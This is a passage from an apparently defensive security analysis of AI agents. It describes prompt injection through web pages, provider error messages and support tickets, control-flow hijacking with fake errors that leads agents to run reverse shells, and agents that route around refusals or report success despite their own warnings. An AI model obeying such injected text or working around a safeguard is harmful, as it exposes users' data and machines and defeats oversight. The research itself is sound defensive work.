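A model that resists every text in such a catalogue may still comply with a request worded differently. *The Framing Gap* tested six models with invented secrets. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every open request to leak the secret, but it complied in up to 100% of trials when the researchers presented the same leak as a mandatory integrity check, a configuration field or a message to a trusted-looking server. The zeros in Rall and colleagues' results therefore show resistance to 1,068 particular texts, most of them variations on old ones.

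Lan and colleagues call the leak rates in the eBay experiment a lower bound because they used simple instructions, but that holds only for agents built like theirs. The rates may overstate the risk for better-protected agents, since the paper acknowledges that the set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the standing instructions contained no security rules, and the software did not clean the page's text.

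They also argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. They tested only one model, and the available evidence gives their argument little support. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave no clue of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover many kinds of harmful action, and the participants' skill varied, so they can't be compared directly with the eBay figures. Still, they make it unlikely that a leading model in a real product would leak in 88% of cases.

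Whatever the model, both experiments start once the agent has reached the hostile page. For a deployed agent, the chance of a leak in any one task is roughly

P(leak) = P(reads the page) × P(obeys, having read it) × P(the request gets through, having obeyed).

The experiments mainly measure the second factor, and Lan and colleagues' network tests concern the third. Suppose one task in 100 leads an agent to a hostile page, the agent obeys 2% of the time and nothing blocks the request. The chance of a leak is then 1 in 5,000 per task. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a month should expect about two leaks a month, even though its model resists 98% of attacks. The first factor is the least certain because it depends on how well attackers can get their pages into the search results for the tasks they target.

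Invented secrets make leaks easy to count, but they don't resemble much of what companies want to protect. The sample key in Lan and colleagues' paper contains the words "secret" and "API key", which could alert a model or a filter, whereas a contract price looks like any other number. Rall and colleagues add that they counted only the complete theft of one secret, although an attacker could also profit from learning about internal processes or market strategies. On the other hand, a model might protect real customer records more carefully than a made-up code, but neither experiment compared the two.

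Both experiments also used a single agent that could both read the web and access the secret. In the furniture maker's divided system, the attack on company files would first have to reach the operator agent, but the attack through link previews could take the €4.10 figure directly from the research agent's brief.

Lan and colleagues avoided commercial products because of terms of service and possible legal risks. Researchers have to test a finished product from outside to find out how it behaves. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) did this with chatbots whose inner workings the researchers could not inspect, and logged the web requests the chatbots made. As with the test of ChatGPT in *The Framing Gap*, a log without leaks does not show which safeguard worked.

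### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported instructions to AI agents from Alibaba Cloud, whose services he was paying to use. His agent was using the company's official command-line tool, which lets people and agents manage rented servers, databases and storage by typing commands. After about an hour of normal use, many of the agent's calls began to fail.

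Some of the failed calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" and asked the agent to send back:

- the user's login name and the email address attached to their code changes;
- the computer's public internet address and, if it was a cloud machine, its provider, region and instance;
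- the agent's name and model, taken from settings and configuration files;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools.

The developer's queries needed none of this information. The last item would already be in the agent's context window, like the secret in the eBay experiment. To get some of the others, the agent would have to read files or settings on the user's computer, which a programming agent can usually do.

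The developer checked whether somebody had tampered with his computer or the connection. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he repeated the requests with other programs and got the same text whenever they identified themselves exactly as the official tool. The text disappeared when he changed the version number or computer type in that identification. The connection used a valid Alibaba certificate, and he found nothing on his Mac that could have altered the traffic. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's systems, although another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

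Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text as a security measure. It said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered its risk controls, which blocked the requests and asked for details about the environment where the task was running. The company said it wanted these details to distinguish suspicious automation from normal use and improve its detection of abuse, and would use them only for security.

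Whatever its purpose, the text was an attempted indirect prompt injection that addressed the agent instead of asking the user for permission. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer says he sent nothing, and The Hacker News reports that the company has not said whether it received data from anyone else.

The case also differs from the experiments in how the text reached the agent. An attacker with a hostile web page has to get the agent to visit it, but an agent that manages Alibaba servers has to contact Alibaba. The provider therefore controls the supply chain, which is the strongest position on Luo and colleagues' scale of attackers. A valid certificate proves who sent a response, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to obey instructions in that response. A list of approved domains might not help either, because it would have to include the provider.

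Alibaba Cloud promised to use such countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that does not fully explain why the developer also received the text after a single request with the tool's exact identification. His earlier heavy use may have marked his account or connection as suspicious. If it did not, the text could also have reached agents that had made only a few ordinary requests.

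## Leaks through ordinary search queries: MosaicLeaks

Even without an attack, a research agent that has read a private fact may put it in its next search query. For example, the furniture maker's agent searches for wood glue under €4.10 a kilo. Restricting which web addresses an agent may open does not prevent this, because the query goes to a search service the system is supposed to use.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outsider could learn by reading such queries. The team, mainly from the business software company ServiceNow, also trained a small model to write queries that reveal less.

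### Three queries about Lee's Market

The mosaic effect is the disclosure of a secret by several messages that are each harmless alone. The paper illustrates it with Lee's Market, a fictional food retailer. The agent first has to find out how much the company's online traffic grew in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in an internal document. The next question builds on that answer and asks in which year Instagram's content share was 15%, which the agent has to look up on the web. Along the way, it sends three web queries:

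1. "Lee's Market 2020 online traffic growth"
2. "Lee's Market pandemic year digital sales"
3. "Instagram 15% content share what year"

An observer learns from the first query what the agent wants to know, but not the answer. The second rewords the same question, which suggests that the agent has not found the figure yet. The third doesn't mention Lee's Market, and a filter that examined it alone would find nothing to block. But the agent has stopped asking about traffic growth, and the query includes a percentage that the earlier ones did not. The observer can guess that the agent found its answer after the second query and is now using it, which would mean that Lee's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

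This is only a guess, since the 15% could also have come from the user's request. To find out how often such guesses are right, the researchers needed many tasks with known secrets.

### 1,001 chains of questions

Each of the 1,001 tasks in MosaicLeaks is a chain of two to seven questions, in which the answer to one question supplies a detail for a later one. The private documents are spreadsheets, emails and reports from three invented companies. A fixed collection of web pages stands in for the internet. A language model generated the candidate chains. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,761 of them, rejected 760 and edited most of the rest.

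The researchers wanted tasks that tempt an agent to leak but can be solved without leaking. For each question that led from one document to another, they had a model write two or three web queries and discarded the question if none contained the linking detail. The leak rates therefore come from unusually risky tasks and probably overstate the risk in everyday office research.

A second language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, played the observer. It received the agent's web queries and nothing else, and the researchers tested it at three levels:

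- **Intent:** the observer guesses which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answers:** the observer receives specific questions about the company's documents and tries to answer them from the queries.
- **Unprompted claims:** the observer states private facts about the company without receiving any questions.

The same model then compared the guesses with the chain's real questions and with a list of private facts from the documents. Gurung and colleagues consider unprompted claims the most serious leak, because the observer has to notice what the queries reveal without help. They acknowledge that the answer test slightly overstates leakage, since its questions point the observer towards connections it might otherwise have missed.

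MosaicLeaks defines its main leak rate as the share of chains in which the observer recovered at least part of a private answer or claim. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, the rate was 34.0%. The observer also worked out the agent's intent in 51.1% of chains, which the leak rate does not count. The model answered every question correctly in 48.7% of chains.

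MosaicLeaks tested six models without further training. Leak rates ranged from 9.7% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 42.9% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Gemma 4 also solved the most chains, 63.6%, so an agent can research well without a high leak rate.

Some of the leaking queries had little chance of finding the answer. In one chain about MediConn Solutions, an invented healthcare company, Qwen3 searched the web for the share of the firm's infrastructure that had moved to the cloud. Only the internal files contained that number, but the observer could see from the query what the agent was looking for.

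### How the privacy reward assigns blame

Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that earned a reward more likely. They first rewarded only progress on the task, such as finding the right document. The share of fully solved chains rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the leak rate also rose, from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model sent 7.4 web queries per chain, up from 3.8, which gave the observer more information.

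They then trained the model again with an added penalty for leaks. It was hard to decide which queries to penalise. In the Lee's Market example, penalising all three queries equally would discourage the two that had not yet revealed the figure as much as the one that did.

The agent sends its queries in batches, so the researchers calculated a separate penalty for each batch. They used a classifier, a small model trained to estimate the probability P that a set of queries leaks a private fact. For a batch w, let W be all the web queries for the previous question and the current one, up to and including w. The researchers calculated two costs:

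direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The direct cost measures how much the batch leaks by itself. The mosaic cost measures how much the batch adds to what earlier queries revealed. Probabilities up to 0.5 don't count toward either cost. The penalty is the larger of the two costs.

Suppose the classifier gives the first two Lee's Market queries a probability of 0.3, the Instagram query alone 0.1, and all three together 0.9. If the Instagram query is a batch of its own, its direct cost is zero and its mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. It receives a penalty of 0.4, and the earlier queries receive none. If the earlier queries had already reached 0.8, the Instagram query's mosaic cost would be only 0.1. The direct cost penalizes a batch for what it reveals by itself, so a batch that repeats an already leaked secret still receives a penalty even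 though it adds nothing to the total.

The penalty for leaking is at most 0.5 points. A batch of queries that finds the right document earns 1.25 points, and one that searches in the right place without finding it earns 0.25. Even with the maximum penalty, a successful batch still scores 0.75 points, more than a batch that leaks nothing but fails to find the document. The model scores highest when its queries find the document and reveal nothing, and it gains little by searching less.

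The results fit these incentives. After privacy-aware training, the model solved 58.1% of chains and leaked in 6.5% (9.9% in an earlier version of the paper). It sent 5.1 web queries per chain, more than before any training, so the improvement must come from what the queries contain. In the MediConn chain, it searched for cloud migration trends in healthcare technology, without the company's name or any internal figure.

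Both penalties contributed to this result. The leak rate was 15.1% with only the direct penalty and 14.5% with only the penalty for leaks that arose from a combination of batches.

In tests, the classifier detected 76% of the leaks, and 62.5% of its alarms were correct. It also needs a list of the private facts, so a company training its own model this way would first have to compile that list. Because W covers only two questions, training does not penalise a leak that emerges only over a longer stretch of the chain.

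The researchers repeated the training with two other small models. Training for the task alone raised the leak rate from 25.9% to 43.9% for OLMo 3 7B and from 0.7% to 18.8% for Gemma 3 4B. With privacy-aware training, the rates were 9.0% and 3.7%. Gemma 3's starting rate was low because the untrained model hardly used the web, and it solved only 7.4% of chains. The observer almost never guessed a secret from the untrained model's few queries, so lucky guesses cannot explain much of the leakage in the other models.

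### Warnings and redaction

A company that uses someone else's model cannot retrain it, but can add a warning to the instructions or filter the outgoing queries. Gurung and colleagues tested both, and the table shows their results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Version | Chains fully solved | Chains with a leak | Web queries per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Untrained, with a privacy warning | 44.5% | 25.5% | 3.2 |
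| Untrained, details from company files removed | 48.8% | 11.6% | 3.9 |
| Untrained, all names and figures removed | 42.5% | 3.8% | 4.3 |
| Trained for the task alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the task alone, details from company files removed | 57.1% | 17.1% | 7.5 |
| Privacy-aware training | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |
| Privacy-aware training, details from company files removed | 57.5% | 2.0% | 5.2 |

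The warning told the agent that outsiders might see its web queries and that it should avoid leaking company information through them. A quarter of the chains still leaked. The model mainly searched less, which would explain why it also solved fewer chains. The researchers saw little change in how it worded its queries. The same warning reduced Gemma 4's leak rate from 9.7% to 1.9% but made no difference to StepFun's model or to the version of Qwen3 trained only for the task.

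Redaction worked better. The researchers used spaCy, a standard program for analysing text, to find names, dates, percentages, sums of money and similar details. One filter removed the company's name and any such detail that the agent had already seen in the company's files. This cut the untrained model's leak rate by about two thirds without reducing the number of chains it solved. A stricter filter removed every name and figure from every query. It stopped more leaks but made the searches less useful, because a search engine can't return much about Instagram, for example, if the query doesn't mention it.

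This kind of filter has to recognise a private detail to remove it. It could delete €4.10 from the furniture maker's query, but it would probably miss the same information in a search for glue "slightly cheaper than four euros ten". It also cannot hide what the query is about.

### A more capable observer

These rates depend on how well the observer combines the clues. Gurung and colleagues gave the same set of queries to StepFun's model and Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model from Anthropic. Each model acted as observer and then judged its own guesses.

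| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Leak rate with StepFun | Leak rate with Opus 4.7 | Intent revealed, with StepFun | Intent revealed, with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained for the task alone | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| Privacy-aware training | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

Privacy-aware training still did a lot to protect private facts, but much less to hide intent, which the training penalty did not cover. Although the model had learned to leave out names and figures, Opus worked out what the agent was researching in three quarters of the chains. Intent may be the information that matters most to a company planning a takeover, or to a furniture maker that does not want its supplier to know it is looking elsewhere.

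Some of the increase may come from more generous judging. When the researchers compared the two models' judgments of queries from untrained agents, the models agreed fairly well on which private answers had leaked but only weakly on intent.

The observer in the experiment saw every web query and knew that they all belonged to the same task, an advantage that a real observer might lack. A company that divided its queries between several search services would reveal less to each. But a search service usually knows which customer is paying for the queries, so removing the company's name from the text protects it less from the service than from an observer who sees only the text.

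Other limits make it hard to apply the figures to real products. The companies are synthetic, and the main results for Qwen3 come from 344 chains about one of them. The researchers used a single agent design and did not test long research reports. They also acknowledge that users are unlikely to ask questions in these artificial chains. The three models they trained have between 4 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Larger models may need privacy-aware training less, since the untrained Gemma 4 leaked in only 1.9% of chains when given the privacy warning, fewer than Qwen3 did after the training.

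### From one connected source to another

ChatGPT's deep research sends queries to the services a user has connected as well as to search companies. Johann Rehberger demonstrated in 2025 that queries to connected services can carry data from one service to another, and he describes the test in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*.

Rehberger connected ChatGPT to Linear, a task tracker for software teams, and to his own server, which recorded every query it received. He then asked deep research to list all open issues with their status. ChatGPT sent his server sensitive information from the Linear tickets. One query combined the name of a live service with login details from several tickets.

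Rehberger had made this more likely by planting instructions in a ticket and in the description of his server's search tool, so his test does not show how often it happens without an attack. But nothing in the product's design prevented it. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, ChatGPT could use information from connected services in its web searches. Rehberger found that those searches went to Bing and Shopify and could also include ChatGPT's stored memories about the user.

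OpenAI required a custom server for deep research to offer exactly two tools, one for searching and one for fetching a document, so the agent could not use it to change or delete anything. But a search tool receives whatever text the agent puts in the query, so a server that offers only search can still collect data from all the other services the user has connected.

Rehberger also accidentally caused ChatGPT to start looking for a way to post a message on Slack, because one of his tickets still contained instructions he had written for an old test of a different agent.

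He advises users not to combine sensitive sources with untrusted ones in the same research task. The furniture maker could follow this advice by connecting its contract files for one task and an unfamiliar supplier database for another, but the comparison it wants needs information from both. ChatGPT showed the outgoing queries in a side panel, but a task often ran for more than ten minutes, and few users would watch the whole time.

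### What the network traffic reveals

An observer who cannot read an agent's queries can still learn from which websites it visits. Websites normally encrypt pages and their full addresses, but the internet provider can often still see the domain name. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested what such an observer could work out about the user's request. Both this observer and the one in MosaicLeaks are at level C5 on Luo and colleagues' scale of attackers.

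The risk is mainly to agents running on the user's own machines, because requests from a cloud-based agent, such as the one in ShadowLeak, do not cross the user's network. A company that moves its research agent in-house to keep its documents private therefore exposes the agent's browsing to a different observer, someone watching the company's network. The agents in the study visited roughly 70 to 140 domains per request in a short time, which made their traffic easy to distinguish from a person's.

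To carry out the attack, the observer runs a similar agent on public questions and records which domains it visits. The observer then gives a language model a few of these questions with their lists of domains, followed by the victim's list, and asks it to reconstruct the victim's request. In the main experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o five examples and asked it to reconstruct 20 requests.

The paper claims that its attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" of the requests. This figure reflects how closely the reconstructions matched the originals, not the share of requests reconstructed. A language model rated each reconstruction from 0 to 1, and the ratings averaged 0.77 for matching the original's purpose and 0.735 for calling for the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for matching the specific subject. If the user asked for a comparison of Italy's and Spain's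 visas for remote workers, a reconstruction about work visas in southern Europe would count as largely successful. The internet provider would learn that the furniture maker is comparing glue suppliers, but would not learn the contract price.

An observer can also build a profile of the user over several requests. The researchers created fictional people, each with 32 traits such as occupation, religion and income, and generated a week of research requests for each person. From the domains alone, a language model inferred up to 19 traits per person with a score above 0.7, and between 12 and 14 for most people. Some of the highest scores were for traits that are easy to guess. The model scored 0.98 on health insurance and 0.90 on whether the person was a military veteran, but most American adults are insured and have never served.

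An observer could often infer a request's purpose from only some of the domains. The score for purpose hardly changed, at 0.765, when the observer saw 40% of the domains, and fell to 0.61 at 10%. A language model rated reports based on that 10% about as good as the full versions. An agent that visited far fewer sites would reveal less and cost less to run.

The researchers also tried to confuse the observer by running decoy requests on related topics at the same time. One decoy reduced the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five reduced it to 0.565. Each decoy is itself a research task, so running five could multiply the bill by about six.

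The attack assumes that the user has not hidden the domain names, for example with encrypted domain lookups or a virtual private network (VPN), which routes all traffic through another company. Jeong and colleagues regard network-level protection as the only robust defence, but they also list VPN operators among the possible observers. A company that uses a VPN therefore has to trust the VPN operator instead of its internet provider.

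## From a web page to a privileged agent: hijacked orchestrators

In the cases described so far, private data left the system through the agent that browses the web. Hostile text can travel the other way, from a web page through other agents' messages to an agent that can run code or send mail.

### A false error message

Suppose the furniture maker's research agent opens a supplier's price list and finds what looks like an error message. According to the message, the list can only be read by downloading it and running it as a program. The research agent cannot run programs, so it reports the problem to the orchestrator. The orchestrator looks for a workaround, as it would with a real error, and asks the operator agent, which has a code shell, to download and run the file. The operator agent gets all its work from the orchestrator, so it treats this as a normal request and runs the attacker's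 program on a machine with access to the firm's contracts.

This is control-flow hijacking, because the page determines which agent the system calls next and what that agent does. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) explains the attack by distinguishing data from metadata. Data is the content that agents produce, such as a list of prices, and metadata is the information they use to coordinate, such as error messages and progress reports. The orchestrator chooses its next step largely from the metadata, so a page that imitates an error message can make the system act, rather than only spoil its report with false data.

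In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy. A deputy is a program with more authority than whoever is making a request, and it is confused when it uses that authority for someone who should not have it. Here the operator agent has permission to run code on the firm's machine. The supplier does not, but its request reaches the operator agent as an instruction from the orchestrator. Checking the operator agent's permissions would not stop the attack, because the agent is allowed to run code.

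### Attacks on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems, changing the default settings as little as possible. A typical system built with AutoGen, one of the toolkits, had an orchestrator, agents that browsed the web and opened files, an agent that wrote code and another that ran it. The agents used OpenAI and Google models from 2024.

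In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page that contained instructions to download a file. In AutoGen and MetaGPT, the agents then tried to view the file and found a false error message with instructions to run it. In Crew AI, the instructions to run the file were on the page itself. The file contained a reverse shell, a short program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it. The researchers did not disguise the code. They modified the agent that runs code to record each success instead of opening the connection.

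The table shows how often the attack succeeded. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, ten for each combination of two user requests and three styles of error message.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
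| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The three AutoGen versions differ in how they choose the next agent. Magentic-One and Selector use an orchestrator, and Magentic-One's orchestrator also keeps a written record of the task. Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order and has no orchestrator for an attacker to mislead, but it was no safer. The agent that runs code still gets its turn and can see part of what the others have written.

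The paper's summary gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for attacks from a hostile web page. But the figures for individual models average 67% to 77% for the three AutoGen versions, 53% for Crew AI and about 49% for MetaGPT. The paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages with those for files already on the user's computer, which makes its headline result too low.

The attack's success rate depended on how it was delivered. When one page contained both the false error and the program, the attack worked on AutoGen in only about 20% of attempts. A screenshot of the redirecting page, with no machine-readable text, succeeded in 27% to 36%. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss some of these attacks.

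The models' safety training offered little protection. GPT-4o refused 72% of direct user requests for a reverse shell and never ran one. When the request came from a hostile page, systems using the same model ran the shell in 58% to 90% of attempts.

Triedman and colleagues also tried three older prompt injection texts, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. They conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different kind of attack that works even on agents that resist prompt injection. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because a false error that tells an agent to run a file is itself an indirect prompt injection. The results show that a plausible error message can work where three older texts failed. An agent also trained to resist false errors might have done better.

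### Refusals that did not stop the system

In several runs, one agent recognised the danger and the system went ahead anyway. In a Crew AI run, the agent that runs code decided that executing the hostile file could be a security risk. It made up a harmless file and ran that instead, then noticed that this hadn't produced the contents the user wanted. It read the hostile file again, and the orchestrator told it to run the program.

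In an AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce anything malicious. The agent that opens files then wrote its own reverse shell as an example of a dangerous command, with a comment warning against running it, and the agent that runs code ran it. In other runs, which used Crew AI, the coding agent added warnings to the hostile program but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to proceed.

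An orchestrator that treats a refusal like any other failed step will look for another way to complete the task. To prevent this, a designer could make certain refusals final, so that the software stops the task or asks the user. The paper did not test this or any other defence.

A user asked one AutoGen system to describe a harmless file. After doing so, the system explored the rest of the folder unprompted, found one of the researchers' attack files and executed it.

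Stealing data took more steps than opening a reverse shell and succeeded less often. In Crew AI, the agents had to compile a profile of the user from private records, download a script and use it to send the profile to the attacker. With GPT-4o in every role, this worked in 27% of attempts that started from a web page, compared with 62% for the reverse shell. With GPT-4o mini instead, it worked in 3%. But an attacker with a reverse shell could copy any files the agents can access, so the lower figures understate the risk to private data.

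### Newer models and requests from other agents

All four models are now old. Newer ones are better at recognising obviously harmful instructions, but instructions that resemble ordinary work are harder for them to catch. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces, including a law firm where an attacker could plant text in case notes and stored documents. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most of the openly harmful instructions, but far fewer of those that looked like routine steps.

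In the same tests, attacks through web pages in a financial setting succeeded 18% of the time, less than a third of the rate for the legal documents. The researchers attribute this to agents being less likely to treat web pages as authoritative. That caution may help the research agent, which reads the page directly, but it helps the operator agent less if the orchestrator has rewritten the page's instruction as a task.

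*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether a request from another agent alone was enough to make an agent with command-line access run a malicious program. Every model complied. The researchers infer that models apply different security standards to other agents than to people. The test assumes that the attacker already controls the requesting agent, so it measures only the last step of an attack that starts on a web page.

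### ServiceNow's agents recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another for steps they cannot do alone. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how an attacker could exploit this with text in a support ticket.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises tickets, and the other can also create and change records. He then set up an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read other people's.

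From this account, Costello filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. Any agent reading the ticket was to copy the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one before doing anything else, and to find a more capable agent if necessary. When the administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, that agent could not make the change itself, so the platform found the second agent, which could. The ordinary user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

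By default, the agents acted with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the user who had written the text, which made them confused deputies. The data never left ServiceNow, so restricting web addresses or outgoing traffic would not have stopped the theft. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user administrator rights and, where email was enabled, to send records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

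The attack relied on several default settings. Agents that a company publishes to the same channel automatically join one team and become visible to each other. The standard language models also supported this discovery between agents. Costello writes that even administrators often do not know about the components that match tasks to agents.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company would not change the product. Costello agreed that the behaviour was not a bug, and he told The Hacker News (2025) that this alarmed him because the settings are easy to overlook. ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw that AppOmni's research uncovered in the same agents, according to CyberScoop.

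ServiceNow's answer is understandable, because the feature is meant to recruit more capable agents. But each customer has to discover that the default settings let text from any ticket reach agents with much greater powers. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, published a demonstration without success rates, so we know that the route exists but not how reliable it is.

Costello recommends that companies require a person's approval each time an agent tries to make a change or send an email. He also advises them to check a setting that is off by default but can override this requirement. Dividing agents into small teams would keep the agent that reads tickets from finding the one that edits records, though he acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse whatever the agents within one team can do. Approval works only if the person notices that copying a confidential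 ticket has nothing to do with the task.

### Fourteen attacks on a system of six agents

The Cornell and AppOmni tests each covered one kind of attack. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared 14 attacks on one system that analyses companies' financial filings. The system had an orchestrator and five agents that retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The agents had instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers prepared 50 hostile texts for each attack and counted a success whenever an agent acted outside its role.

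They grouped the attacks by route:

- **User input (19%):** the attacker tries to override the orchestrator's instructions or redefine its task.
- **Tool outputs (43%):** the instructions arrive in a retrieved document, a reply from an outside service or the description of a tool. Documents worked best, at 48%.
- **Messages between agents (31%):** one agent's report contains instructions for another, imitates a system message, or is so long that it pushes the receiver's own instructions out of the context window.
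- **The orchestrator's coordination (28%):** hostile text sends work to the wrong agent, corrupts the combined result or keeps the orchestrator from stopping.

The percentages probably overstate the risk for any one model. Paul and Nandy tried each attack on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported only the highest rate, so the percentages for different attacks may come from different models.

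The order of the routes also depends on what the attacker controls. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that attackers did more harm by controlling an agent than by corrupting a tool's output. A hostile agent can adapt its messages to the replies it receives, which a fixed document cannot do. In a system that researches the web, tool outputs matter most at the start of an attack, because a stranger can publish a page and normally needs one to take over an agent.

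Paul and Nandy then added four defences. The first gives each message between agents a cryptographic signature, which proves who sent it, and a record of which agents contributed to it. The second filters messages at every agent's boundary, checking their format and length and looking for instructions. The third uses ordinary software to restrict each agent to the tools its role requires. The fourth monitors messages for unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

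| Route | Instructions only | Signatures | Filters | Tool limits | Monitoring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

The result for signatures is the hardest to believe, because a web page that misleads the research agent can get a hostile message signed without forging anything. The agent writes the message itself, and its software signs it like any other. Paul and Nandy's argument that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature does not address this case. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that attacks can spread between agents without access to the channels between them, since a compromised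 agent passes them on through its normal output. Like the valid certificate on Alibaba Cloud's messages, a signature identifies the sender without making the content safe to obey.

Signatures help against impersonation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent by a name written in the message, which injected text can fake. The record of contributors could also help if the operator agent's software used it to reject any request derived from a web page, but the defence Paul and Nandy describe only sets aside unsigned messages.

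Their numbers raise further doubts. They say signatures prevent three of the four attacks in the messages group, but do not say this of the fourth, overlong messages, which succeeded 28% of the time. If that attack still worked as often, the group's average would be at least 7%, but the table gives 2.8%. The filters check length at every agent's boundary, so they should have caught some of the overlong messages, yet the group's rate stayed at 31%.

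The paper also states that the four defences together reduced successful attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rates in its table average about 3.2%, whether or not they are weighted by the number of attacks in each group. Some of the rates also don't match a whole number of successes. For example, 4.6% of the 200 attempts on a route would be 9.2 successes, and no whole number of successes gives 4.6% when the three models' 600 attempts are pooled.

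Restricting tools has a sounder basis, because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. According to Paul and Nandy, it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, since an agent can do harm with the tools its role requires. The furniture maker's operator agent needs both its shell and its mail tool, so this defence wouldn't stop the attack with the false price list. A designer would have to split those tools between agents or keep web text away from the agent that has both.

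The filters also wrongly flag 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, a task with 15 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). The researchers refined their hostile texts only against the agents' instructions. An attacker who knew about the filters could refine the texts against the filters too.

### Subagents that inherit hostile text

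Some orchestrators create new agents, called subagents, during a task. The software may give each subagent a copy of its parent's conversation for context. If the parent has read hostile text on a web page, the copy includes that text. The text can then reach a subagent that did not exist when the system opened the page, without anyone sending that subagent a message.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, demonstrated this with the open-source agent OpenClaw. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history, without mentioning the file. When they used the word in a message to the subagent, it read out the file.

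The researchers write m(a) for the parent's memory and m(b) for the child's. Full copying means that m(b) = m(a) when the child starts. If the main agent's memory contains a hostile text ε, each child starts with a copy and passes it to its own children, so one injection can reach every later descendant. In OpenClaw, this applies to subagents that hold a continuing conversation. A subagent created for one job gets ε only if it is in the part of the context that the parent passes on.

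Removing the text from the parent does not remove it from the copies. If the furniture maker's orchestrator reads a hostile finding, creates a subagent and then discards the finding, the subagent may still act on it. A correction the user makes after the subagent is created would not reach the subagent either.

OpenClaw's subagents also received almost all of its tools, regardless of their job. In one demonstration, a subagent obeyed instructions to run a program disguised as an audio file and set it to start whenever the user logged in. In a second, a subagent that reported Bitcoin prices shut down another subagent that was tracking them, because a message told it to. An attacker could use the same power to stop an agent that checks the others' work.

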